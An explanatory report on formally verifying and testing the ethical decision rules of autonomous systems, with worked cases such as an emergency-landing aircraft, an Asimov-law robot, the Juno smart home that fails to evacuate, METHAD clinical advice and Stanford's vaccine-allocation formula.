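| Empty field (8 sets) | empty field alone; with road; with power lines; with people; with road and power lines; with road and people; with power lines and people; with all three |
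| Road (4 sets) | road alone; with power lines; with people; with power lines and people |
| Power-line field (2 sets) | power lines alone; with people |
| Field with people (1 set) | people alone |

The aircraft lands among people only when no other site is available. Like the original paper, the table ranks the road above the power-line field, because landing in the field adds a risk to objects on the ground. Dennis and Fisher's later version counts both as damage to property, so the aircraft could choose either when both are available and the empty field is not. That affects two of the 15 sets, but not the one in which the aircraft lands among people. A reviewer should also ask about the sixteenth set, which contains no sites, because an aircraft without fuel will come down even if no site is available.

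Varying the available plans is one way to organise the search. Dennis lists two others that the team used for the aircraft. In one, the plans had no names and the environment tried every combination of violated concerns, much as in the consequence engine. In the other, the plans were fixed but any of them might fail, in which case the aircraft had to try the next one.

The researchers used that last method for a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on and matches every evasive move. For each of the four ethical concerns, they proved that if the chosen plan violates the concern, every plan not yet tried violates something at least as serious. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to check each property.

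These four properties do not guarantee that the aircraft chooses the most ethical option. After a left turn has failed, the aircraft can return to base, which risks a collision in the air, or make an emergency landing, which carries the same risk and two lesser ones. Returning to base is clearly better, and the aircraft chooses it. But an aircraft that tried the landing first would also satisfy all four properties, because both plans have the same worst violation. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind can establish that the aircraft always chooses the most ethical option.

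The proofs also take the ranking as given. In a third case, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight on towards a crewed aircraft. The paper's text ranks a collision with the crewed aircraft as the most serious outcome, and the researchers report that the aircraft turned left, but the program listing gives the four ranks in reverse order. Under the paper's definition, an aircraft with those numbers would continue straight on, and a proof that it chose the least bad option in its ranking would still succeed. The reversal is probably a slip in the listing, but it shows why a team also needs checks like the landing case, which compare the program's choice with an answer that people have worked out for themselves.

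### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

The governor that ranks options by Asimov's laws comes from Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Each option, or task, is a place for the robot to walk to. The governor compares two tasks on four measures, in order, and moves to the next only if the tasks tie:

1. how close the human would come to danger
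2. how far the robot would be from the place it was ordered to go
3. how close the robot would come to danger
4. how far the robot would have to walk or, if the human is still far from danger, how long it could wait at the meeting point before the human arrived.

Without some tolerance for small differences, a task that kept the person one centimetre further from danger would override a direct order. The researchers therefore gave each of the first three measures a threshold beyond which a task is good enough. In most of their robot trials, the threshold for human danger was 1.5 metres. Tasks that leave the person 1.6 metres and 3 metres from the danger count as equally safe, so the choice between them depends on the order given. If either distance is below the threshold, the task with the larger distance wins, so 1.6 metres beats 1.2 metres.

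These thresholds are part of the ethics. For example, raising the one for danger to the robot would make it protect itself from risks it would previously have ignored.

The robot selects a task x if this condition is true:

```
∃x ∀y≠x ( x ◁ y )
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and x ◁ y means that x is preferable to y. So the rule fires only if one task is preferable to every other.

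Bremner and colleagues wrote one property for each law. The first is that the robot never chooses a task if another is better for the human. If t2 ≺ t1 means that task 2 does better than task 1 on human danger, the property is:

```
□( B(current_task(t1)) → ¬P(t2 ≺ t1) )
```

The second property is that if the chosen task takes the robot further from where it was ordered to go, the alternative must be more dangerous for the human. The third is that if the chosen task is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative must be more dangerous for the human or less obedient.

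With two tasks, there is one pair to compare. Each of the first three measures can favour either task or neither, which makes 3³ = 27 combinations before the environment adds the other facts. Three tasks make three pairs and 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The effect on running time was dramatic:

| Tasks | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
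| 3 | None | Not completed | Stopped after one week |
| 3 | Consistent, with no cycles | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

The researchers ran these on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. A newer machine would be faster, but a fourth task would raise the first count to 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, so adding tasks would soon outweigh the gain from better hardware.

The three-task search also turned up a different problem. The researchers tried to prove that the robot always chooses something:

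```
◇( B(current_task(t1)) ∨ B(current_task(t2)) ∨ B(current_task(t3)) )
```

The checker quickly found a counterexample. The environment supplied the result for each pair separately, so the results could form a cycle in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. No task beats both of the others, so the rule never fires and the robot has no current task. An exact tie on every measure would have the same effect.

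Real distances cannot form such a cycle under these rules, because they have a definite order. Bremner and colleagues therefore restricted the environment to supplying consistent comparisons, and gave informal proofs that the robot's comparisons would be consistent. With this restriction, they proved that the robot always chooses a task. The proof took about three days.

The kind of threshold matters here. Suppose a designer instead treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than half a metre. These three tasks then form a cycle, even though every number is accurate:

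| Task | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from ordered place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 1 m |
| B | 1.3 m | 2 m |
| C | 1.6 m | 3 m |

A and B count as equally safe, and A beats B because it is closer to the ordered place. B beats C for the same reason. But C is 0.6 metres safer than A, so C beats A. Because each option loses to another, the robot would do nothing while the person walked on towards the danger. With the fixed threshold of 1.5 metres, C is the safest, followed by B and then A, so there is no cycle.

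A robot that froze like this would satisfy all three of the Asimov properties, because each starts with "if task 1 is the current task". A property of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so a checker can report success without testing q. In the manuscript in the University of the West of England's repository, for example, the three Asimov formulas refer to a belief named current_plan, but the robot's rules add one named current_task. If the researchers had run the checker with those names, the formulas would have been true whatever the robot chose.

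This is probably a slip in the write-up, and a reviewer could check this against the code that Bremner and colleagues have published. A good general precaution is to put a deliberate fault into the program, such as swapping the first two laws, and confirm that the checker finds it.

### When to use a theorem prover

In trials by Bremner and colleagues, the robot sometimes compared five tasks, two from its ordinary controller and three it generated to intercept the person. The model checking covered only two or three tasks. To cover five, or any other number, a team needs a general argument.

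Theorem proving supplies one. An engineer writes the program's rules and the required property as logical statements and derives the property from the rules, while software checks each step. For the first Asimov property, the argument is short:

1. Suppose the robot has chosen x from any number of tasks. Its rule fired, so x is preferable to every other task.
2. The comparison makes x preferable to y only if x is better for the human, or if they tie on human danger and x wins on a later measure.
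3. In either case, y is not better for the human than x.

This argument applies to five tasks as well as three. A second argument shows that the robot always chooses something. If the comparisons have no cycles or ties, they put the tasks in a single order from best to worst, so any finite list of tasks has a best one.

Theorem proving is the better choice when there is no fixed limit on the number of options, or when the property concerns quantities such as distances and doses, which can take infinitely many values. Model checking suits a component with a limited number of yes-or-no inputs, especially while the program is still changing. It runs automatically and returns a counterexample when the property fails. A failed proof attempt, by contrast, may mean that the property is false or that nobody has found the right argument yet. Bremner and colleagues also saw it as a drawback of some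 other techniques that a person may have to guide the proof or rewrite the program by hand.

The methods also work together. Bremner and colleagues' informal proofs that real comparisons are consistent justified the assumption that made their three-task search feasible.

### Putting the ethics into the planning

A governor usually evaluates one action at a time, and verifying it more thoroughly does not change that. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their consequence engine cannot detect when an acceptable action will lead to a situation where every available action is unethical.

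Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, deal with this by making the planner itself obey the ethical requirement. Their planner looks for a policy, which says what to do in every state the system might reach. The problem it solves is:

```
maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)
```

Here π is the policy, V(π) measures how well it does the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the chosen moral principle. In the simplest version, the developer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering them. If no policy meets the requirement, the problem has no solution, and the developer has to reconsider the task or the ethics. The planner can also calculate how much the moral requirement reduces the system's performance on its task, which the paper calls the "price of morality."

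Developers often take the simpler approach of adding penalties for bad behaviour to the goal the system already maximises. A large enough reward for finishing quickly can then outweigh the penalty. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer development errors and needed less time with Svegliato and colleagues' method than when they modified the decision model directly. This is good evidence for keeping the task and the ethics separate. It does not show whether the method is better than a governor, because the experts did not compare the two, or how developers without their training would do. The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the planner's model. If the model wrongly assigns zero probability to a forbidden state, the policy may lead the system into it.

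### Fuzzy rules and the logic of obligation

Rules that work with degrees of truth need a different kind of model. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* turns them into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and conclusions and bars stand for the rules that connect them. Tokens in the circles carry a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and each rule has a number for how strongly the people who wrote it believe in it. Software then builds a graph of the situations the net can reach and uses it to look for faults.

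One of these faults is circularity. If rule 1 derives P2 from P1, rule 2 derives P3 from P2, and rule 3 derives P1 from P3, the program may loop forever. The method can also find a rule that never fires because nothing supplies one of its conditions. These checks are useful when the conclusion of one rule feeds into another, as when one set of rules estimates a risk and a second decides what to do about it. They concern the structure of the rules, so they cannot show that a risk score of 0.7 was correct.

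In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) combine model checking with the logic of obligation. They automatically build a simplified model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then check it using temporal logic queries. An engineer could check, for example, whether the system can ever take a forbidden action. The work is a prototype, and the experiments tested whether the computation was feasible.

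### An emergency call one minute late

To check rules with deadlines, the model must include a clock. Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this with ALMI's rule R3, which requires a call within four minutes of a fall unless the user refuses. The engineers draw the robot's design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the mathematical language in which the rules are also expressed, and a model checker searches the design for behaviour that the rules forbid.

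The comparison has to treat the robot's measures differently from its actions. A rule that applies above a certain temperature does not require the robot to have a thermometer, since it could get the reading from the heating system. Ordinary methods of comparing a design with a specification do not make this distinction, so the researchers use a method that does.

In their example, the designers have accidentally made the robot finish its current job before it deals with an emergency. The robot has announced dinner and is fetching ingredients when the user falls. From that point, the counterexample reads:

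```
HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock,
AbandonFetchingIngredients, tock, tock,
humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport
```

Each tock is one minute, and there are five between the fall and the call, one more than the rule allows. The robot took three minutes to abandon the ingredients and another two to establish that the user agreed and make the call. This design would also fail the repaired rule, R3′, which has the same four-minute deadline. The team could change the design so that the robot drops the ingredients as soon as it detects a fall, and then rerun the check.

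### From the model to the robot

These results all apply to a model, and the robot may be running something different. For the 2015 consequence engine, for example, the researchers took a Python program that chose actions by a weighted sum and rewrote it in Java with a strict order of priorities so that AJPF could check it. In their probability calculations for the grid version, the robot always saved at least one of the two people and saved both about 28% of the time. In trials of the original program, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results differed mainly because the simulated robot could reach any square in a single step.

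Bremner and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by translating the robot's actual Python rules automatically. To do this, they restricted what programmers could write in a rule and treated much of the surrounding Python as part of the environment. For full assurance, they recommend developing a model checker that works directly on Python code.

Their model left out the code that compares distances with the thresholds. The checker received only the results, such as "task 1 is better for the human", and confirmed that the robot used them properly. If the comparison code had a sign the wrong way round, the robot would head for the more dangerous option and every proof would still succeed. This is an easy mistake to make. The manuscript says the symbol ≺ means that the first task is better, but its formal definition makes the first task worse. The threshold code is short, and a few ordinary tests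 on either side of each threshold would find such an error.

Teams can also generate the robot's code from the checked model. Calinescu and colleagues point to existing tools that do this for RoboChart. Generating the code removes the risk that a programmer will misread the design, but the team then has to trust the code generator and whatever else runs on the robot. When a proof relies on assumptions about the world, as in the three-task search, a monitor on the robot can raise an alarm if those assumptions stop being true.

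Even if the model matches the code perfectly, the input facts remain unchecked. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say that their agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". The same qualification applies to every B in the formulas above. If ALMI's fall detector misses a user lying behind the sofa, the event HumanOnFloor never occurs, and the robot can go on fetching ingredients without breaking R3.

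## Testing whether the rules give the right answers

Engineers can prove that a program follows its rules and still release rules that give bad answers. One safeguard is to show the rules to the people affected and ask whether the rules match their values. Because of a fault in a system they had worked on, Dennis and Fisher argue that more checking is needed even when those people approve the rules and the program follows them.

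### The smart home that would not evacuate

The system was Juno, the smart-home program. Juno passes each decision to HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), software that can apply several moral theories to the same description of a situation. For this version, the researchers chose the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, it forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one, such as killing one person and using their organs to save five.

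In the published example, it is night and the house is on fire. The program can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. It works out the consequences from these statements, where := means "is true exactly when":

```
lights_on           :=  turn_lights_on
people_can_see      :=  lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house  :=  evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
danger_in_house     :=  fire
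people_are_safe     :=  people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis, includes the line about danger that Dennis and Fisher's shorter version leaves out. Without that line, nothing in the model makes a fire dangerous.

Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe is worth +10. The example gives no other values, so the rest count as 0. The programmer also lists the intended consequences of each action. Turning on the lights is intended to make the lights be on, and an evacuation attempt is intended to make people leave the house.

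Doing both is plainly the right answer. Here is how it fares against the five conditions:

| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | It has no listed value, so 0 | Passes |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | lights_on is intended and worth −1 | Fails |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | lights_on is worth −1 and people_leave_house 0 | Fails |
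| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | lights_on (−1) leads to people_are_safe (+10) | Fails |
| 5. The total is above zero | −1 + 10 = 9 | Passes |

HERA tests whether one thing caused another by changing the first and recalculating the second. If the lights are off, people cannot see, so they cannot leave and are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of their safety, and because it has a negative value, it is a bad means to a good end.

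The other options also fail, because an action's total must be above zero. Turning on the lights alone totals −1, while attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing neither both total 0. With no action permitted, Juno uses its do-nothing fallback, and the residents stay in the burning house.

Changing the numbers would not help much. Even if safety were worth a million, making the total 999,999, the lights would still be a bad means and the house would still not evacuate. The fourth condition makes sense when the bad means is a death, but this model applies it equally to a slightly higher electricity bill.

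Dennis and Fisher admit that they did not fully understand the conditions when they wrote the example. If specialists missed the problem, a resident asked to approve the model would probably miss it too, because every statement in the model is reasonable and its values rank safety well above electricity.

Dennis and colleagues had already proved that Juno does evacuate under two other moral theories. The property they checked was:

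```
□( B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate) )
```

D(evacuate) means that the program has attempted an evacuation. The model checker tried every combination and sequence of contexts, and the property held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian versions. The utilitarian version probably passed because it chooses the highest total, and of the totals above, 9 is higher than 0 and −1. The Kantian version probably passed because its principle forbids only using people merely as a means, and here the residents benefit from the goal. So approving a set of facts and values under one theory is little evidence of what decisions they will produce under another.

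The property requires only an attempt to evacuate people, so a program that tried to evacuate them in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody found the door. Requiring that people leave the house would be safer.

### Repairing the model

The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to fix the double-effect version. Dennis and Fisher lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. In that model, lights_on is worth 0 and a new consequence, electricity_consumed, is worth −1. Nobody's safety depends on the electricity being used up, so the action passes the fourth condition.

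This repair does not fully fix the published example. The action now passes the second condition as Dennis and Fisher word it, because neither intended consequence is negative. (The formula printed beside their wording is stricter and would also reject a value of 0.) But the action still fails the third condition, because neither intended consequence is positive. The house would not start an evacuation even in a daytime fire, when it does not need the lights. The published model is simplified, so the actual program may not have this fault.

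A programmer might respond by listing people_are_safe as an intended consequence of an evacuation attempt. That works for both fires but fails on a quiet evening with no fire. People are then safe whatever the house does, so an evacuation attempt gets the +10 and passes all five conditions. Turning on the lights alone fails the third condition, and so does doing neither. Every option HERA permits includes an evacuation attempt, so the house would try to evacuate every evening.

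Dennis and colleagues' 2021 design uses a better method, in which Juno infers the goals of each action. They added this because they had found that users struggled to list the goals themselves. A consequence counts as a goal of an action only if it is a goal of the whole system and the action causes it. With no fire, evacuating does not make anyone safe, so safety is not a goal of evacuating and the third condition correctly fails. They built this for the Kantian version, but it would work here too.

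| Situation | Should the house evacuate? | Published model | Cost moved to electricity | Cost moved, safety always intended | Cost moved, safety intended only if the action causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at night | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fire by day | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No fire at night | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No fire by day | No | No | No | Yes | No |

### Building a test set

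The four situations in that table form a small test set. Hardly anyone would dispute their answers, yet they are enough to reject three of the four models. A test set for a real component needs required outcomes, boundary cases, changes that should not affect the answer, and deliberate errors in the rules.

Required outcomes are the answers that people agree the program should give. They should agree on them before anyone runs the program, because it is easy to find reasons for an answer they have already seen. Dennis distinguishes general requirements, such as overriding safety concerns and legal limits, from detailed scenarios with an agreed choice. "Evacuate whenever there is a fire" is general enough for a model checker to test in every context. A scenario might be a fire that starts while the children are playing a video game and a parent is wrapping presents. The tests should also include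 cases in which the component should hold back, such as the two rows with no fire, because without them the house that evacuates every evening would get a perfect score.

Boundary cases lie just on either side of a limit in the rules. For example, ALMI's repaired rule bans an emergency call for one minute after a fall if the user refuses help. Testers should try a call at 59 seconds and another at 61. They should also try a user who refuses and then stops responding half a minute later, a case the rule doesn't account for. Some of the most important limits, such as the number of ambulances or vaccine doses available, are outside the rules. Testers should also try leaving inputs blank, since programs often treat "unknown" as zero or false.

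When nobody is sure of the right answer, a tester can run the same case twice, changing only something morally irrelevant, and check that the answer stays the same. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. The house should treat a fire the same way whatever the residents' names are, and an aircraft should not prefer a landing site because it comes first in the list. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns moral rules from cases judged by ethicists, and the program relies on a similar principle. If two cases have the same ethically relevant features to the same degree, an action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. When the ethicists' judgements conflict in this way, either one judgement is wrong or the description of the cases is missing something ethically relevant.

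A related kind of test checks the direction of a change. For example, making a fire more dangerous should never change the house's decision from evacuating to not evacuating. Somebody still has to make an ethical judgement about which changes are irrelevant and which direction is right. The tests also need to specify some required outcomes, because a house that never evacuates anyone would pass a test that only checks whether changing people's names changes the decision.

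Engineers can use deliberate errors to check test sets as well as proofs. In mutation testing, an engineer changes one rule and sees whether any test fails. If none does, either the change makes no practical difference or the test set is missing a case.

GenEth's rule for driver assistance, for example, determines whether a car should take control from its driver. The program scores each option on five duties, which include keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. Under one clause of the learned rule, an option is preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on the speed limit and no more than 1 point worse on preventing harm. In one of the six cases used to learn the rule, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores 2 points better on the speed limit but 2 points worse on preventing harm, so the clause does not apply.

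Suppose an engineer deletes the part about harm. The clause would then favour taking control from the driver on the way to hospital. The other five cases would come out as before, so a test set without the hospital case would miss the error. Repeating this for every clause and number in a rule set gives a much better idea of what the tests cover than counting the tests.

### Comparing answers with experts

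A test set with agreed answers covers the easier cases. For harder ones, researchers have checked whether ethicists agree with a program's answers. In their ethical Turing test, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and driver assistance. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers (88%), and on every question a majority agreed with it. (Anderson and Anderson's text gives 28 questions for each subject, but 140 answers from five ethicists means 28 in total.)

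The figure includes the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were also cases from which the program had learned its rules. Outside ethicists' answers to those questions still show whether other people share the judgements that went into the rules, but they are little evidence of how well the rules handle new cases. Only about 11 questions were new.

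Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the result by rewriting the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features. This might remove ambiguity, but it could also raise the score without improving the rules, because the ethicists would be looking at the features the program already uses. If the program omits something important, a question that also omits it will not reveal the problem.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change their mind. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and they consider this the least suitable of the four subjects for a machine. Their view is relevant to ALMI, whose most difficult rule concerns a user who refuses help.

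Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, tried a wider range of medical cases. Their program, METHAD, advises on whether to go ahead with a treatment. People chose its 20 inputs, such as the likely gain in life expectancy and whether the patient is able to make the decision, and drew the connections between them. The program then learned from cases how strong each connection should be. It outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

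The researchers took 69 cases from medical ethics textbooks and other published collections. Where the source gave no preferred solution, the team's own ethicists estimated what a hospital ethics committee would most likely decide. The team trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this for three different splits, training ten models on each. When a score of 0.5 or more was counted as approval, METHAD matched the expected answer in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Each test had about 23 cases, so 75% is roughly 17 right and 6 wrong.

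| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Most of these groups are too small for their percentages to mean much. The scoring is also crude. A program answer of 0.55 counts as agreement when the experts' answer is 1.0, but 0.45 counts as a mistake when the experts' answer is 0.6.

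The most worrying error occurred with competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline a blood transfusion. METHAD's support for treating them against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many of its training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had been a good reason to treat, and the program had not learned that a patient's refusal can outweigh this. Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding more versions of cases in which autonomy decided the matter. This repair may have contributed to the good result for refusals in the table. If so, that result is weaker evidence than one on a type of case the team had not worked on.

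An overall percentage can hide an error like that. Refusals make up 11 of the 69 cases. A program that overrode all 11 and got everything else right would score 58 out of 69, or 84%, which is better than METHAD's result on test cases. A team should therefore set a separate standard for each type of case before testing, and for some types the standard should be no errors.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the program gives the same answers as these experts in these cases. Meier and colleagues aim to reproduce what ethics committees typically recommend, and they do not regard the committees' decisions as objectively right. They did not measure how often two committees would agree with each other, so it is hard to say whether 75% is poor or close to the best anyone could expect. They also left out the principle of justice, which covers fairness between patients, because countries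 and theories differ so much on how to share out medical resources. A hospital that had to share out something scarce would need to test the fairness of those decisions separately.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine faced that problem in December 2020, when it had 5,000 doses of the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine and many more staff who needed one. It ranked its employees with a formula. People wrote the rules and a program applied them, with no machine learning involved (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*).

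The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reproduced a slide of the formula, which the hospital confirmed was genuine. Each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48, and people with higher scores came earlier in the queue. The AI Incident Database sorts the variables into three categories. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* give more detail:

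| Category | What affected the score |
|---|---|
| Employee | Age, with points for people of about 65 and over or 25 and under |
| Job | How common Covid-19 was in the person's job role and department |
| Job | The percentage of tests that were positive in the job role and department |
| Job | The job role's share of all the Covid-19 tests collected at the hospital |
| Public health | Guidelines from the California Department of Public Health |

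BigDATAwire questions whether a job role's share of all tests reflects the risk to the people in it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 office staff each take one test and 50 intensive care doctors each take ten. The office staff account for 1,000 tests and the doctors for 500, so the office staff have twice the share even though each doctor needed testing ten times as often.

The list for the first 5,000 vaccines included only seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training), although many of the 1,300 were treating Covid-19 patients in person. One told reporters that residents were the ones the hospital asked to intubate patients (Route Fifty, *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, 2020). The list also included senior faculty who had worked from home since March, according to a letter from the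 chief residents.

The hospital's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, told The Stanford Daily that the result depends on what a hospital wants to achieve. Giving more weight to the risk of severe illness or death moves younger staff down the list, while giving more weight to direct care of Covid-19 patients moves other people down. This is a fair point, because the disease was far more dangerous to a 68-year-old than to a 29-year-old. But Michigan Public (2020) reported that Stanford's leaders had told residents the formula favoured the health workers at highest risk of infection. By that standard, it was wrong to put staff who worked from home ahead of staff who worked in intensive care. Stanford apologised and changed its method to prioritise workers in high-risk clinical settings.

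A trial run on the staff list would almost certainly have shown the problem. Andrew Beam, an epidemiology professor at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the developers could have emailed staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, and then checked who would get a dose. Stanford already had most of this information. The developers only needed to sort the list, take the first 5,000 people and count the residents among them.

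Mary Leonard, chair of the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders "did not recognize that essentially none would fall in the first wave". A trial run that looked only at the first 10,000 places would have seemed satisfactory. Testers needed to set the cut-off at the number of doses the hospital actually had.

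They also needed time to act on the result. The chief residents wrote in their letter that leaders knew about the error on Tuesday 15 December, three days before vaccinations began. Sehgal declined to comment on that, but said the early lists were for review and people had published them and taken them as final. If he is right, Stanford had planned to check the output but let the list out before finishing the check.

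Counting residents reveals a bad result but does not explain it. Leonard blamed age. An email among residents also gave another reason, that residents rotate between units and so had no assigned location. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that they received zero points for location as a result. A tester could separate the two explanations by changing one input at a time. They could take a 29-year-old resident in intensive care, fill in the location and see how far the resident moves up the list, then leave the location blank and change the resident's age to 66.

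If the problem was largely due to the blank location, adjusting the weight given to age would not have solved it. When the location was missing, the formula needed to stop and prompt for the person's workplace, instead of counting their risk there as zero.

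## Checking the facts and predictions the rules depend on

Stanford's blank location field was a missing input fact. Faults like this can make a component fail even when its rules are good and its program has been proved correct, because the proof takes the facts as given. Bremner and colleagues accept that, in an unpredictable world, engineers cannot show that a system always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons.

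In January 2026, a self-driving Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars a month earlier, after Texas officials said they had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year. It is not clear that these cars have a separate ethical component, but one would not have helped here, because a rule against passing a loading school bus has no effect if the component receives a false report that the signals are off.

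### Four kinds of input error

| Error | Example with a home-care robot | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: a sensor or classifier gives a false report, or none | The fall detector misses a user lying behind the sofa | Better sensors, and tests on realistic falls |
| Prediction: a forecast turns out wrong | The robot expects the user to get up unaided, but they cannot | Comparing forecasts with what happened |
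| Timing: a fact arrives late or is out of date | The user refuses help, then loses consciousness | A time limit on how long each fact stays valid |
| Vocabulary: the rules have no term for what is happening | The robot can detect a refusal but not unconsciousness | A new measure, and a rule that uses it |

Better sensors do not fix a rule that lacks a fact it needs. ALMI's original rule R3 failed unconscious users even when the robot correctly recorded that they had not agreed to a call. The added measure, userResponsive, fixes this, but the robot can get that measure wrong too. A deaf user might not answer the robot's question, or the robot might mistake a voice on the television for a reply.

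To check whether the component's vocabulary is missing a term, a team can take descriptions of real incidents and fill in the component's inputs by hand. If two incidents call for different actions but produce the same inputs, the vocabulary lacks a term to distinguish them. Testing the sensors one by one will not reveal this gap, because each sensor may be working correctly.

Different facts need different time limits. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a user's consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot processes its sensor readings in fractions of a second. A refusal of emergency help needs its own limit, because the user's condition can change within a minute.

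### One person in danger, then two

The consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified came from an experiment with real robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One ran the engine, and one or two others stood in for humans. The stand-ins drove towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that they could not detect. They did steer away from nearby obstacles, so the robot running the engine could save one by getting in its way.

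Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. It assumed that a "human" would continue in a straight line at the same speed. This was not quite true, but each new simulation started from the latest positions, so the errors stayed small as the robot approached.

With one "human" in danger, the robot saved it in every run. The researchers then added a second, equally far from the hole, and ran the trial 33 times. According to a blog post by Winfield (2014), the robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 (9%) and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in 19 runs (58%).

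The robot had enough time to save one of the two "humans". Videos of the failures showed it setting off towards one, turning towards the other, and arriving too late for either. Nothing in the engine favoured one over the other, and the controller kept no record of which rescue it had begun. The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment. The engine therefore sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was on its way before the second appeared.

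This was partly a failure of prediction. Each simulation assumed that the robot would complete the move under consideration, and this assumption failed when the next simulation sent the robot the other way. Each choice was reasonable under the rule, but together they saved nobody. A tie-breaking rule would probably have helped, but Winfield and colleagues left one out because they thought the choice should be made on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

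Because there were only 33 runs, the true rate of saving at least one could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The trials also provide little evidence about perception, because a motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position and the researchers told the robot where the hole was. A robot that had to find the hole with its own camera could fail in ways these trials could not reveal.

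### The same dilemma on a grid

Dennis and colleagues used the program PRISM to calculate the chance of each outcome in their grid version of this scenario. One human never fell into the hole, and the other fell with probability 0.71875.

| | Robot trials | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Saved at least one | 58% | 100% |
| Saved both | 9% | 28% |
| Saved neither | 42% | 0% |
| How the humans moved | Steadily towards the hole | 50% chance of moving at each step |
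| How far the robot could move before choosing again | A few centimetres | Any distance |

The robot's first move was always to the far corner of the grid, the closest it could safely get to its goal. The hole then lay between it and the second human, which is why that human fell so often. Choosing at random among equally good squares would have changed the result.

The robot on the grid also completed every move in one step, so it could never turn back halfway through a rescue, and turning back caused the worst results in the trials. The figure of 0.71875 is exact for the grid, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly expected at least one survivor every time.

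### How accurate each fact has to be

In an invented example, a fleet of care robots attends 200 falls a year in which the user is unresponsive, and the software misreads 5% of these as refusals, perhaps because it mistakes a groan for a "no". This happens in 200 × 0.05 = 10 falls a year. In each one, the repaired rule R3′ forbids the robot to call for the first minute, and no rule requires it to call after that. The robots therefore delay ten calls, possibly for a long time, while obeying every rule.

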